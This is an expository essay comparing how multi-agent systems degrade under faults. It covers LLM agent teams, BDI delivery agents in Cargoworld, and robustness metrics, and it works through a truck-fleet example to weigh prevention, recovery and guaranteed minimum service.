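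Checks can also protect a team that has no hierarchy. A linear team of three scored 76.2 on coding when all its agents were sound and 43.3 when its coder had faulty instructions. Huang and colleagues then told all the agents to challenge the messages they received and added another agent to inspect every message. The score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4 per cent of the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a related finding by Jia and colleagues, who injected faults into three kinds of team. Designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse.

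### When the messages fail instead

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a different ranking when they disrupted the messages between agents instead of the agents themselves. Flat teams did far better than the other two structures, and hierarchical teams did no better than linear ones. The experiments used three models and 100 tasks, including web browsing, software repair and office work. In 15,882 runs, a message arrived incomplete, corrupted, out of date or too late, or did not arrive at all.

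| Structure | Huang and colleagues: average drop with a faulty agent | Zhou and colleagues: success rate with a faulty message |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Linear | 23.7% | 3.3% |

In Zhou and colleagues' linear team, a worker gathers evidence and sends it through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. The flat team keeps this chain and adds a direct link that carries the same evidence from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical team, the worker sends the evidence to a supervisor over a single link.

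The extra link accounts for nearly all of the difference. When the message carrying the evidence was lost, the flat team succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the linear one. When the original request to the worker was lost, the difference was at most half a point, because there was no evidence for either link to carry. The overall figure of 53 per cent also depends on the choice of faults, because five of the six kinds affected the handover that the extra link bypasses.

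Changing the model made much less difference than adding the link. In a matched set of runs, a change of model fixed at most 4.5 per cent of the failures, while a change to the flat structure fixed between 19 and 27 per cent.

The link was less useful against messages that looked valid but were missing evidence. On the software repair tasks, such messages made every run of the flat team fail. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues with no immediate sign of trouble. In the runs with full records, silent failures made up 52 per cent of the flat team's failures, compared with 19 per cent of the linear team's. The flat team's share was higher because it had about as many silent failures as the linear team but far fewer other failures. An operator who watched only for error signals would miss about half of the flat team's failures.

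### Why hierarchy helps some teams and not others

Some studies of language models also find an advantage for hierarchy, but others do not, partly because they mean different things by the word. In the market simulations, hierarchy meant that a head could reassign a missing member's task. In Huang and colleagues' explanation, it means an agent that can compare several answers. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team has a supervisor and only one worker, so there is no second route for the evidence.

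A hierarchy seems to help when it has something in reserve and an agent that knows when to use it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents on different branches of a tree usually do different subtasks, so adding branches adds no redundancy. Merging the branches can also lose information. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), many failures occurred where branches merged, because the combined response left out a fact that one branch had supplied.

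Some types of fault are also harder to notice than others. A head has a good chance of noticing when an agent it assigned a task to drops out, because the agent goes silent. A faulty coder keeps delivering plausible code, so noticing the problem takes a test or a second version of the code.

Even a structure that limits errors may not produce better work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They estimated how much each kind of team amplified errors, with a single agent as 1:

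| Type of team | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 |

Centralised teams score best on this measure, but the measure did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams and tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams beat single agents by 81 per cent. On web browsing, decentralised teams did best, with a gain of 9 per cent. On a planning task, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. As in the market experiments, no structure was best throughout. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that the types of failure also differ between structures.

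*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) has the closest parallel to the market's trade-off between order and flexibility. Teams of up to five agents worked through 20 programming subtasks. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance in some teams and let the agents choose their own in others. The self-organising teams sent more messages, as in the free market, and their agents sometimes overwrote one another's files. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for the teams with fixed assignments.

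However, self-organising teams coped better with slow members, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds under fixed assignments. Self-organising teams were still slower overall, with a median speed 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with fixed assignments. Like design Q, they were less sensitive to one kind of perturbation but had a lower baseline.

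Authority can also affect the baseline directly. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had two teams write a business report on each of 43 laptops. The teams differed only in that one team's manager could reject work and order a revision, up to twice per report. No agent was deliberately faulty. The reports from the team without this authority scored slightly higher for usefulness and clarity, and the team with it used 51.5 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) also found that flat teams did better than hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks.

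In the laptop experiment, the first drafts were equally good, so the loss came from the revisions, which added hedging. Agachan and colleagues argue that this differs from older multi-agent systems, where an order assigned a task and the program's code determined its response. An order to a language model also changes what the model writes. They conclude that a manager's authority improves quality only when the manager can verify the work. A dispatcher can usually check whether a crate has arrived, so a fleet of trucks may gain more from authority than a team of report writers.

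## Measuring robustness in experiments

An experimenter comparing how gracefully two systems degrade has to choose a measure, and different measures can rank the systems differently. The market experiments counted messages and unfinished jobs. Other researchers have measured the share of goals a system achieves as conditions get worse, the performance it loses over time, or its performance under disturbance as a share of its baseline.

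### Counting goals instead of activities

White rejects the simplest measure, the number of agents' activities that succeed, for comparing prevention with recovery. A system that relies on recovery does not try to avoid failed activities, so it scores lower on this measure even when it works as designed.

Suppose two trucks have to make a delivery to a village, and the gate on the usual road is locked. One truck receives a warning about the gate in advance and takes another route, and all five of its activities succeed. The other drives up to the gate, fails to get through, and then completes five more activities to reach the village. Both trucks make the delivery, but the second has an activity success rate of 5/6, or 83 per cent.

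White therefore measures robustness by goals achieved, which in a delivery system means:

delivery success rate = deliveries made / deliveries requested

An earlier, smaller experiment by White, Tate and Rovatsos, in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. When failures were least likely to do lasting damage, agents that made a new plan after each failure made 61.9 per cent of their deliveries, while agents that gave up after a failure made only 19.5 per cent. The share of activities that succeeded was almost the same for both systems, at 90.9 and 89.6 per cent respectively.

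### Prevention and recovery in Cargoworld

White's thesis compares prevention with recovery in Cargoworld, a simulated road network. Its ten vehicles are three trucks, a helicopter, two bulldozers, two armoured personnel carriers and two decontamination vehicles. Two other agents coordinate the vehicles, so a truck facing a blocked road can get a bulldozer to clear it. Delivery requests arrive one at a time, and the cargo always starts at the accessible junction farthest from its destination.

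Between activities, roads close, flood or become slippery, junctions become dangerous, and wind makes flying riskier. White tested three levels of change. At the highest level, there was a 15 per cent chance at each step that at least one road would close, and up to 30 per cent of roads could be slippery at once.

A failed activity could also do lasting damage by destroying the cargo, spilling it and making roads toxic, damaging the vehicle, or leaving the vehicle stuck. White gave all four outcomes the same probability, which was 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A damaged vehicle was more likely to fail again, and further damage could put it out of action. It partly recovered if it stayed idle for a whole delivery request.

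White compared four systems that differed only in how they dealt with failure:

- Agents with no recovery gave up on a delivery after the first failed activity.
- Replanning agents made a new plan after each failed activity.
- Continual replanning agents made a new plan after every activity, whether or not it had succeeded.
- CAMP-BDI agents changed their plans before a predicted failure.

BDI stands for "belief, desire, intention", a common design for agents that commit to plans, and CAMP stands for "Capability Aware, Maintaining Plans". A CAMP-BDI agent predicts the state of the world at each step of its plan and estimates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the step will succeed. If the conditions for a step will not hold, or if confidence is below a threshold (0.95 in these experiments), the agent looks for a better plan. If it cannot find one, the agent that gave it the task can step in,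 for example by handing the delivery to an undamaged truck.

White made 60 runs for each system in each setting, with 100 delivery requests per run. The smaller of the two maps had 27 junctions and 63 roads. The larger had 39 junctions, 83 roads, longer journeys and fewer alternative routes.

On the smaller map with the least change, all the systems except the one with no recovery completed about 98 per cent of deliveries when failures did no lasting damage. When the chance of damage was 75 per cent, replanning fell to 61 per cent and continual replanning to 83 per cent, while CAMP-BDI stayed between 98 and 99 per cent.

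The differences were larger on the larger map with the most change. The table gives the percentage of deliveries made, with some figures calculated from the differences that White reports:

| Chance of each kind of damage | No recovery | Replanning | Continual replanning | CAMP-BDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 94 | 94 | 65 |
| 25% | 9 | 45 | 57 | 66 |
| 50% | 9 | 23 | 38 | 67 |
| 75% | 9 | 15 | 30 | 66 |

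When failure did no lasting damage, replanning was much better than CAMP-BDI. A replanning truck could retry the same slippery road until it got through, but a single failed activity ended a CAMP-BDI agent's delivery because White tested prevention without any recovery. Once failures could do damage, repeated attempts wore out the replanning agents' vehicles and affected later deliveries.

Whether CAMP-BDI degrades gracefully depends on which kind of adversity increases. Its success rate hardly changed as damage became more likely. But on the larger map, the rate dropped suddenly as the level of change rose, from at least 90 per cent of deliveries at the two lower levels to about two thirds at the highest. With no risk of damage, replanning still made 94 per cent of deliveries at the highest level. A single curve of goals achieved against "perturbation" would have shown only one of these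 patterns.

### What prevention costs

White and colleagues give exact costs for the earlier experiment, which used one map and ten runs for each system. The chance of each kind of damage ranged from 20 to 80 per cent:

| | CAMP-BDI, 20% | CAMP-BDI, 80% | Replanning, 20% | Replanning, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries made (%) | about 95 | about 95 | 61.9 | 26.6 |
| Planner calls per delivery made | 9.9 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 19.5 |
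| Activities per delivery made | 15.7 | 16.9 | 21.5 | 29.3 |

CAMP-BDI needed more planning per delivery than replanning did when damage was unlikely, and less when it was likely. But a per-delivery figure can rise simply because agents make fewer deliveries. As damage became more likely, replanning agents carried out fewer activities in total, down from about 1,323 per run to 700, but they made so few deliveries that their activities per delivery rose. Even when the chance of damage was 80 per cent, CAMP-BDI called the planner roughly twice as often in total as replanning did. An operator who pays for computing by the hour would notice the total, while one who charges customers by the delivery might care more about the per-delivery figure.

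In the thesis experiments, continual replanning called the planner most often per delivery in every setting. CAMP-BDI's main drawback was that it sent more messages per delivery than any other system, because its agents updated one another on the state of delegated tasks after every activity. White considers this a crude implementation that better engineering could improve. Without these updates, CAMP-BDI sent fewer messages per delivery than replanning in every world once the chance of damage reached 50 per cent, because its agents had less need to cancel agreements and make new ones.

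### When prevention pays

Prevention is worthwhile when the expected loss from a failure is greater than the cost of avoiding it. If a failure has probability p and would cost L deliveries, and avoiding it costs c deliveries, prevention pays when:

p × L > c

Suppose a truck in design Q, the fleet without a dispatcher, has a 10 per cent chance of crashing on an icy road, and a detour would lose one delivery. If a crash puts the truck out of service for five days, the fleet loses 5 × 9 = 45 deliveries, so the expected loss is 4.5 and the detour is worthwhile. If the truck would instead slide to a halt and lose one delivery, the expected loss is 0.1 and it should take the icy road.

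White's results fit this pattern, but they do not show how low the risk of damage must be for recovery to be the better choice. On the larger map with the most change, the two approaches would break even somewhere between 0 and 25 per cent, a range that White did not test. Even the 25 per cent setting was severe, because a truck that fails on the road with cargo would have a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68 per cent chance of suffering at least one of the four kinds of damage if they are independent.

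The simulation also favoured prevention in two ways. It left out failures that happen without warning during an activity, which no agent could have prevented. And White set the confidence estimates using knowledge of how Cargoworld worked, so they were probably more accurate than a real truck's would be. In a real fleet, agents would miss some dangers and detour around others that did not exist.

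Prevention also needs an alternative to the threatened step and a world that changes slowly enough for predictions to be useful. White expects practical systems to combine prevention with recovery, but the thesis does not test such a combination. CAMP-BDI lets a designer set a different confidence threshold for each activity, so a fleet could be cautious about mountain roads but try again when a loading bay is busy.

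### When the success rate stays constant

A more recent experiment seems to show complete robustness. In *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents*, Tavares da Silva, Santos and colleagues (2026) report that their robots' success rate stayed constant regardless of the failure rate. They simulated a hospital where two patrol robots check whether rooms are ready and two others disinfect them. A room might be too dirty to disinfect, a robot's battery might run low, or an intensive care room might need urgent attention while all the robots were busy.

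Tavares da Silva and colleagues varied the probability of problems from 0 to 100 per cent in five steps, with 30 runs at each. Robots with BDI programs handled low batteries themselves by recharging. For other problems, a central coordinator made a new plan or cancelled a less urgent mission.

The full system's success rate was constant, and it finished most missions, but under 80 per cent of them. Replanning without BDI finished slightly more, at over 80 per cent. Tavares da Silva and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to errors in the simulation. The benefit of BDI was efficiency, because robots that could solve familiar problems themselves called the planner less often and finished sooner.

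A constant success rate is also not enough to make a system robust, and is informative only when considered together with how high the rate is. The system with neither BDI nor replanning had a constant success rate too, because it finished no missions at any failure rate.

Replanning is also well suited to the problems in the hospital, because a dirty room can be cleaned and a low battery recharged, and neither does lasting damage. The result is therefore consistent with the first row of White's table, where 94 per cent of deliveries succeeded with replanning. It does not show what would happen if a failure could disable a robot.

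Counting missions also gives them all equal weight. If the coordinator abandons an ordinary room to disinfect an intensive care room, the number of completed missions may stay the same, although the hospital is better off. A mission that finishes hours late also counts the same as one that finishes on time.

### Performance lost over time

Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues, in *Quantitative Robustness* (2017), include time in their measure. They plot a system's performance during a disturbance and calculate the area between this curve and a baseline. If U(t) is performance at time t and B(t) is the baseline, the loss is:

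D = ∫ (B(t) − U(t)) dt

The integral runs from the start of the disturbance to its end. Dividing the performance achieved by the baseline over the same period gives a robustness score that normally lies between 0 and 1:

Rₐ = ∫ U(t) dt / ∫ B(t) dt

For the trucks, D is the number of deliveries lost. If one truck is out of service for two days, design Q loses 18 deliveries. Design P loses 20, or 200 if the dispatcher's truck breaks down. If every truck is equally likely to fail, P's average loss is (9 × 20 + 200) / 10 = 38, about twice Q's.

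Fast recovery reduces the loss. In a ten-hour day, P loses 10 deliveries for each hour that its dispatcher is out of action. If a mechanic can repair the truck in less than 1 hour 48 minutes, P loses fewer than 18 deliveries and does better than Q with a truck missing for two days. Kantert and colleagues call a system's built-in resistance to a disturbance "passive robustness" and its ability to recover "active robustness". The area combines the two, so a quick recovery can make up for a deep drop.

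This is also the measure's main weakness, because a short, deep drop can have the same area as a long, shallow one. P could lose 18 deliveries by stopping completely for almost two hours, while Q loses the same number by running slightly below its normal rate for two days. The difference would matter to a hospital waiting for blood, though perhaps not to a shop restocking its shelves.

Kantert and colleagues calculate a separate long-term score for the period after the disturbance, using the same ratio until performance returns to its target. If it never returns, they use the ratio at which it settles. They warn that these two scores are not comparable. For example, a fleet that settles at 90 per cent of its baseline scores 90 per cent, while one that recovers fully, climbing steadily from 50 per cent to its baseline, scores 75 per cent.

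The score also depends on the length of the measurement period. When the dispatcher's truck is out for two days, P scores 0 over those two days. Over ten days that include eight normal ones, it makes 800 of a possible 1,000 deliveries and scores 80 per cent. Over the same periods, Q's score rises from 90 to 98 per cent. Researchers can therefore make almost any temporary failure look minor by measuring for long enough afterwards.

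### Sensors and traffic lights

In one test, Kantert and colleagues used a network of battery-powered sensors that relay messages through one another to a central node. During an attack, some sensors failed to pass messages on. With the standard routing method, the share of messages that arrived fell to about 30 per cent. With a method in which sensors learned to avoid unreliable neighbours, the share recovered to nearly 100 per cent before the attack ended.

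The new method scored 91 per cent for robustness during the attack. Kantert and colleagues give the standard method 70 per cent, but this appears to be a mistake. The standard method lost 112 out of a possible 160, which is 70 per cent, so its robustness score should be 30 per cent.

The new method did worse on energy use, which depends mostly on how many messages the sensors send. Its detours around unreliable neighbours required extra transmissions, and the sensors kept using them after the attack ended. A third version occasionally tried excluded neighbours again. It delivered slightly fewer messages during the attack, with a score of 89 per cent, but its energy use later returned to roughly the earlier level. The new method is therefore the most robust for delivering messages, but not for saving energy. Kantert and colleagues leave open how to combine the two results.

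Their energy score also depends on an arbitrary number. The formula needs a quantity for which more is better, so they subtracted the number of transmissions from 120. This turned normal use of 77 transmissions into 43 and the second version's use of 105 after the attack into 15, which gave that version a long-term score of 15/43, or 35 per cent. Subtracting from 200 instead would have given the same sensors a score of 95/123, or 77 per cent. A ratio is meaningful only if zero means none of the quantity being measured, as it does for deliveries.

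In a traffic simulation with 27 junctions, Kantert and colleagues blocked one road for 40 minutes and compared three ways of controlling the traffic:

| | Vehicles per hour during the blockage | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic lights | 5,250 | 75% |
| Lights that adapt to traffic | 5,534 | 79% |
| Adaptive lights and route advice | 6,312 | 90% |

All three scores use the same baseline of 7,000 vehicles per hour. But adaptive lights improve traffic flow even when no road is blocked, so part of their four-point advantage over fixed lights may be unrelated to the blockage. The score also depends on what counts as the system. Traffic on the blocked road fell to zero under all three methods, but the network as a whole was robust because drivers could use other roads.

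### Performance as a share of the baseline

A simpler measure ignores the shape of the curve and compares performance with and without a disturbance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses this version, in which accuracy is the share of tasks an agent completes:

R = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that normally completes 80 per cent of its tasks and completes 60 per cent under disturbance scores 0.75 (60/80). The researchers tested single agents built on 15 language models, but the same formula would work for a team. They used two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. The second simulated customer service at an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

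In the fault test, the agents' tools had a 20 per cent chance of failing, for example by rejecting a login. The environment test changed the tools' names or data formats, and the prompt test used five rewordings of each task.

Most models scored close to 1 on the fault and environment tests. Their scores varied much more on the prompt test, and the latest models generally did only modestly better than older ones. The researchers found it counterintuitive that agents could cope with real technical faults but not with a change of wording.

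This may be partly because the faults were easy to overcome. If each attempt to use a tool fails independently with a probability of 20 per cent, an agent that tries up to three times fails only 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time. A tool that stays broken for an hour would be a harder test. The researchers note that their disturbances cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

They also average the three scores into one. An agent that scores 0.7 on reworded requests and 1 on the other two tests gets an overall robustness of 0.9. This average hides the weakness its users are most likely to notice, because users often reword requests, while a company's data formats may stay the same for years.

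The cap at 1 hides any improvement under disturbance, such as the gains Huang and colleagues found when deliberate errors helped some teams of language models. It also lowers the average score when results vary by chance. If an unaffected agent happens to score 1.05 times its baseline in one test and 0.95 times in another, the capped average is 0.975 instead of 1.

Finally, the ratio compares only totals, so it doesn't measure changes in individual tasks. If an agent normally completes tasks 1 to 50 out of 100, but completes tasks 51 to 100 under disturbance, it still scores a perfect 1, even though the result of every task has changed.

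### How a ratio can favour a low baseline

If one random truck breaks down for a day, both fleets make 81 deliveries on average, which is 90 per cent of Q's baseline and 81 per cent of P's. Q is more robust by this measure, but only because its baseline is lower.

Q could even improve its score by doing less work. Suppose its owner limits the fleet to 81 deliveries a day. Q then makes 81 deliveries with either nine or ten trucks working, so its score rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The limit benefits no customer and loses nine deliveries each day that all ten trucks work.

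The same thing happens with White's results for the larger map with the most change. Agents with no recovery made 11.2 per cent of deliveries when failures did no damage and 9.0 per cent at a 75 per cent chance of damage, a ratio of 0.80. Agents that continually replanned fell from 94.3 to 29.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.31. The ratio therefore ranks agents that gave up after any failure far above agents that made more than three times as many deliveries in the same conditions.

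Using one baseline for every system, as in the traffic experiment, removes this effect. With a common baseline of 100 deliveries, P and Q both score 81 per cent on average after losing a truck. But the score then reflects ordinary performance as well as robustness, because Q would score only 90 per cent even before losing a truck.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* aims to separate reliability from ability, so that an agent does not look robust merely because it is good at the tasks. Using the ratio of each system's performance to its own baseline does this, but the ratio cannot show which agent will complete more tasks under the disturbance. Researchers can show both by reporting performance with and without the disturbance next to the ratio.

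### Systems whose members come and go

All of these measures are harder to use in an open system. Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues reviewed research on such systems in *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration*. They use "measures" to mean safeguards, such as reputation systems and rules with penalties, and note that researchers still need to quantify how much these safeguards improve robustness.

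They define robustness as the extent to which performance remains stable despite faults or failures. In an open system, however, the number of agents, their identities and their abilities are usually unspecified, so it is unclear which baseline to measure stability against. Suppose ten trucks in an open market make 90 of 100 requested deliveries on Monday. On Tuesday two trucks leave and three join, and the eleven trucks make 95 of 120 requested deliveries. Total deliveries have risen, but deliveries per truck have fallen from 9 to 8.6 and the share of requests met has fallen from 90 to 79 per cent. Any of these measures could be the baseline, and two of them have fallen even though there may have been no fault.

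Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation by running the same market again without the disturbance. Kantert and colleagues did so for a system in which agents share computing work. They began with 100 cooperative agents and then added 100 that accepted work but abandoned 80 per cent of it. Performance during the attack was 73 per cent of that in the undisturbed run. When the newcomers openly refused all work instead, the figure was 97 per cent, because the cooperative agents could identify and exclude them more easily. The operator of a real market cannot rerun it without the newcomers, and has to estimate how it would have performed.

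These percentages measure only how well the cooperative agents did. That is a sensible choice, but it requires knowing which agents are cooperative. In a simulation the researchers know because they wrote the agents. In a real market, the operator has to infer it from behaviour, and Jin and colleagues describe several obstacles:

- A new agent has few or no ratings, so others cannot predict how reliable it will be.
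- Agents may give false or biased ratings.
- Monitoring costs money, and it may be unclear who should do it or pay for it.

Some of the proposed remedies have weaknesses. Judging a newcomer by the record of similar agents could be unfair to a reliable truck that resembles unreliable ones. Trusting reports about an agent more when they agree helps against isolated false reports, but Jin and colleagues also warn of malicious agents that work together, which could easily submit matching reports. A market can pay for monitoring by charging agents a fee to join, but it may run short of money if few new agents arrive.

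Departures can also distort the results. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent can leave to escape a penalty. Suppose ten trucks each accept ten jobs, nine of them complete all their jobs, and the tenth completes none and leaves. If the market's records cover only current members, they show that all 90 accepted jobs were completed, while the customers' records show that 90 of 100 ordered jobs were completed. In an open system it is therefore safer to count from the customers' orders, which remain on record when a truck leaves.

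## When reduced performance is better than none

The case for graceful degradation rests on the value judgement that, if a system cannot recover fully, sub-optimal performance is preferable to a total loss of ability. White states this judgement when explaining the definition by Hahn and colleagues. The definition describes only how performance should decline and does not rank the outcomes.

Judging whether reduced performance is better than none requires counting what a fleet gives up on normal days to secure it, as well as any harm the system does while damaged. Comparing 81 deliveries with none after a breakdown makes reduced performance look obviously better, but it leaves out both of these.

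### Three levels of fault tolerance

Designers often use backups to hide failures, as when a reserve truck replaces one that breaks down. Cowan, Delcambre and colleagues, in *Adaptation Space*, give three reasons why this may not work: nobody anticipated the situation, the protection was inadequate, or the cause is a security breach, which backups don't help against. An application then has to adapt to the loss of resources to keep offering any service. Fault-tolerance research has traditionally aimed to return a program to its original specification after a fault, but Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2019), in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, point out that this is sometimes impossible.

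Hägg, who proposed the sentinels that watch over other agents, distinguished three levels of fault tolerance, which White summarises:

- Full fault tolerance means that performance and functionality never degrade significantly.
- Graceful degradation means that operations continue with some loss of either.
- Fail-safe means that the system preserves specific vital functions.

One fleet can pass through all three. Suppose design Q, the fleet without a dispatcher, keeps an eleventh truck in reserve. It still makes 90 deliveries a day after one breakdown, then 81, 72 and 63 after the second, third and fourth. After the fifth it makes 54, and its owner might then drop every customer except the hospital.

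Many engineers instead use "fail-safe" to describe a system that switches to a harmless state when it fails. The two meanings can conflict, because a truck that parks when it fails is harmless but no longer supplies the hospital.

### Fewer goals or weaker constraints

According to White, a system can degrade by achieving fewer of its goals, or by relaxing constraints so that it still achieves a lesser version of them. It might extend deadlines, for example, or lift restrictions on resources.

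Suppose customers order 81 deliveries a day from design Q, and four of its ten trucks are out of service for one day. The other six make 54 deliveries, which leaves 27 orders undelivered. If the fleet cancels them, 27 customers get nothing. If it extends the deadlines and always serves the oldest orders first, it carries 27 orders over to the second day, 18 to the third and 9 to the fourth, because a full fleet can make 9 more deliveries a day than customers order. By the end of the fourth day it has delivered all 324 orders, but 54 of them were a day late.

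The fleet therefore has to choose between cancelling deliveries to 27 customers and delivering late to twice as many. Late delivery is probably better for furniture, but cancellation is probably better for fresh fish, because a customer who knows the fish is not coming can buy some elsewhere.

Extending deadlines works only if the loss is temporary. If the four trucks never return, the backlog grows by 27 orders every day, and the fleet eventually has to turn customers away.

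### Specifying what to tolerate

A designer who accepts reduced performance still has to specify which reductions are acceptable. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) introduced the relaxation lattice for this purpose. The lattice is a set of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints, and stronger constraints permit fewer behaviours. As long as a program can satisfy the strongest set of constraints, it meets its "preferred specification". If a change in the environment means it can satisfy only a weaker set, it may also behave in ways that are "undesired but tolerated".

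Suppose the trucks in design Q take orders from a shared list under two constraints: only one truck takes each order, and the trucks take the oldest order first. The lattice has four specifications:

| Constraints that hold | What the fleet may do |
|---|---|
| Both | Deliver each order once, oldest first |
| One truck per order | Deliver each order once, in any sequence |
| Oldest first | Deliver in sequence, but sometimes send two trucks with the same load |
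| Neither | Deliver in any sequence, with some duplicates |

If the radio fails, the trucks cannot tell one another which orders they have taken. They could keep to the sequence and risk two trucks taking the same order, or divide the list by district beforehand and give up the sequence. Both options fall below the preferred specification in the lattice and above the last row, but neither ranks above the other. The designer has to choose between them, and the choice depends on whether a wasted trip is worse than a late delivery.

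Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashed sites and divided networks. They also apply it to problems that need not involve broken parts: programs that read a value too soon after another program wrote it, conflicts over items in a queue, and security breaches in which a program gains powers it should not have.

In *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) describe the relaxation lattice as current practice. In the companion paper, *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, they object to approaches that require the designer to specify every failure mode in advance and design a response to each. A system of n components has 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed components, so this is impractical when there are hundreds of components.

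Shelton and Koopman instead group components by the functions they provide and mark some functions as critical. The system has positive utility, meaning it is still of some use, only while every critical function works. In their example, a lift has to serve all floors, open and close its doors and keep passengers safe. Answering calls is only an enhancement. If the dispatcher component fails, the lift stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets everyone to their destination. The designers did not have to plan for this particular failure, because the motor's controller treats the dispatcher's output as optional.

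To measure how well a system resists complete failure, they propose:

log₂(number of combinations with positive utility) / n

A brittle system, which needs every component, scores 0, and a system that is of some use with any combination of components scores 1. A lift serving ten floors, counted as having 124 components, scores about 0.86. Only about one combination in 140,000 leaves the lift working, but the score is still high because it is logarithmic. Twelve components are indispensable, so if one component fails at random, the lift has about a 10 per cent chance of stopping. On the same measure, design P scores 0.9 and design Q almost exactly 1, although P makes deliveries in only half as many combinations as Q.

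### Weakening requirements at run time

In a more recent method, the system chooses how far to degrade only once something goes wrong. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, treat degradation as weakening a requirement and recovery as strengthening it again, so one procedure can handle both.

They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline on the seabed. The designer sets two limits for each requirement. The optimal requirement is the strongest one worth meeting, and the minimal requirement is the weakest one that is still acceptable:

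| | Optimal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Get close to the pipeline again when visibility is poor | within 5 seconds | within 15 seconds |
| Keep thrust above | 100 newtons | 50 newtons |

The requirements are formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each formula φ has a score ρ(φ), which is the margin by which the vehicle satisfies it. A negative score means that the vehicle violates it. (Researchers in this field call the score "robustness", which adds yet another meaning to the word.) If the thrust is 110 newtons and then falls to 80, the requirement "always above 100" has a score of 80 − 100 = −20. Weakening it to "always above 70" raises the score to 10. The degree of weakening from φ to a new requirement φ′ is the difference:

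ρ(φ′) − ρ(φ) = 10 − (−20) = 30

The procedure then works as follows:

1. A detector watches for listed events, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility.
2. When one occurs, the software uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions.
3. A solver chooses the new requirement and the actions together. It looks for the smallest degree of weakening that makes the requirement achievable, without going below the minimal requirement.
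4. When conditions improve, the solver looks for the greatest strengthening it can achieve, up to the optimal requirement.

In the thrust example, the solver would stop just below 80 newtons, because going down to 70 would give up more than necessary.

In principle, the vehicle should degrade whenever the environment could make the current requirement impossible to meet. Checking this continually would take too much computing, so Chu and colleagues use the listed events instead. An unlisted event could therefore make a requirement impossible to meet without causing the vehicle to weaken it.

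They compared their method with TOMASys, an existing framework that responds to each problem with actions fixed at design time, such as diving several metres after losing sight of the pipeline. In 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipeline with the new method and 49.63 metres with TOMASys, an improvement of about 74 per cent. The new method's results varied more in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30, but slightly less relative to the average, at 43 per cent against 47.

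Chu and colleagues attribute this gain to both the adjustable requirements and the ability to plan new actions for each situation. TOMASys had neither, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from weakening requirements. Testing a version that planned new actions but kept its requirements fixed would have separated their effects.

The method also added an average of 0.35 seconds of computing time to each control cycle, which lasts only 0.5 seconds. The solver failed to find a solution in under 2 per cent of cycles. Chu and colleagues note that the extra time grows with the complexity of the model and the requirements. A fleet of trucks would probably need a more complex model than a single vehicle does.

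### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Systems that degrade gracefully often perform worse when nothing is wrong. Design Q makes 90 deliveries on a normal day and design P makes 100. Suppose one random truck breaks down on a fraction q of days and is back the next morning. On those days both fleets average 81 deliveries, so their overall averages are:

- P: 100(1 − q) + 81q = 100 − 19q
- Q: 90(1 − q) + 81q = 90 − 9q

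P's average is higher by 10(1 − q), so P delivers more in the long run unless a truck breaks down every day. Making 81 deliveries is better than making none, but that does not justify choosing Q, because P's total failures are too rare to cancel out its advantage on normal days.

Q is preferable only if the worst case matters for its own sake, or if customers need some minimum service. If that minimum is 60 deliveries a day, Q always meets it, but P misses it whenever the dispatcher's truck breaks down, which happens on 0.1q of days.

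| Days with a breakdown | P's average | Q's average | Days a year on which P misses the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8 | 89.9 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 98.1 | 89.1 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 90.5 | 85.5 | 18.3 |
| 100% | 81 | 81 | 36.5 |

Q has this advantage only for minimums of up to 81.

How bad a missed day has to be before Q is the better choice depends on q. Let K be the extra harm of missing the minimum, measured in deliveries and counted on top of the deliveries lost. P is still better overall if:

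0.1q × K < 10(1 − q), or K < 100(1 − q)/q

If breakdowns happen on 10 per cent of days, K has to exceed 900 deliveries before Q is worth its lower baseline. A hospital that might lose a patient would probably set K far above that, but a furniture shop would not.

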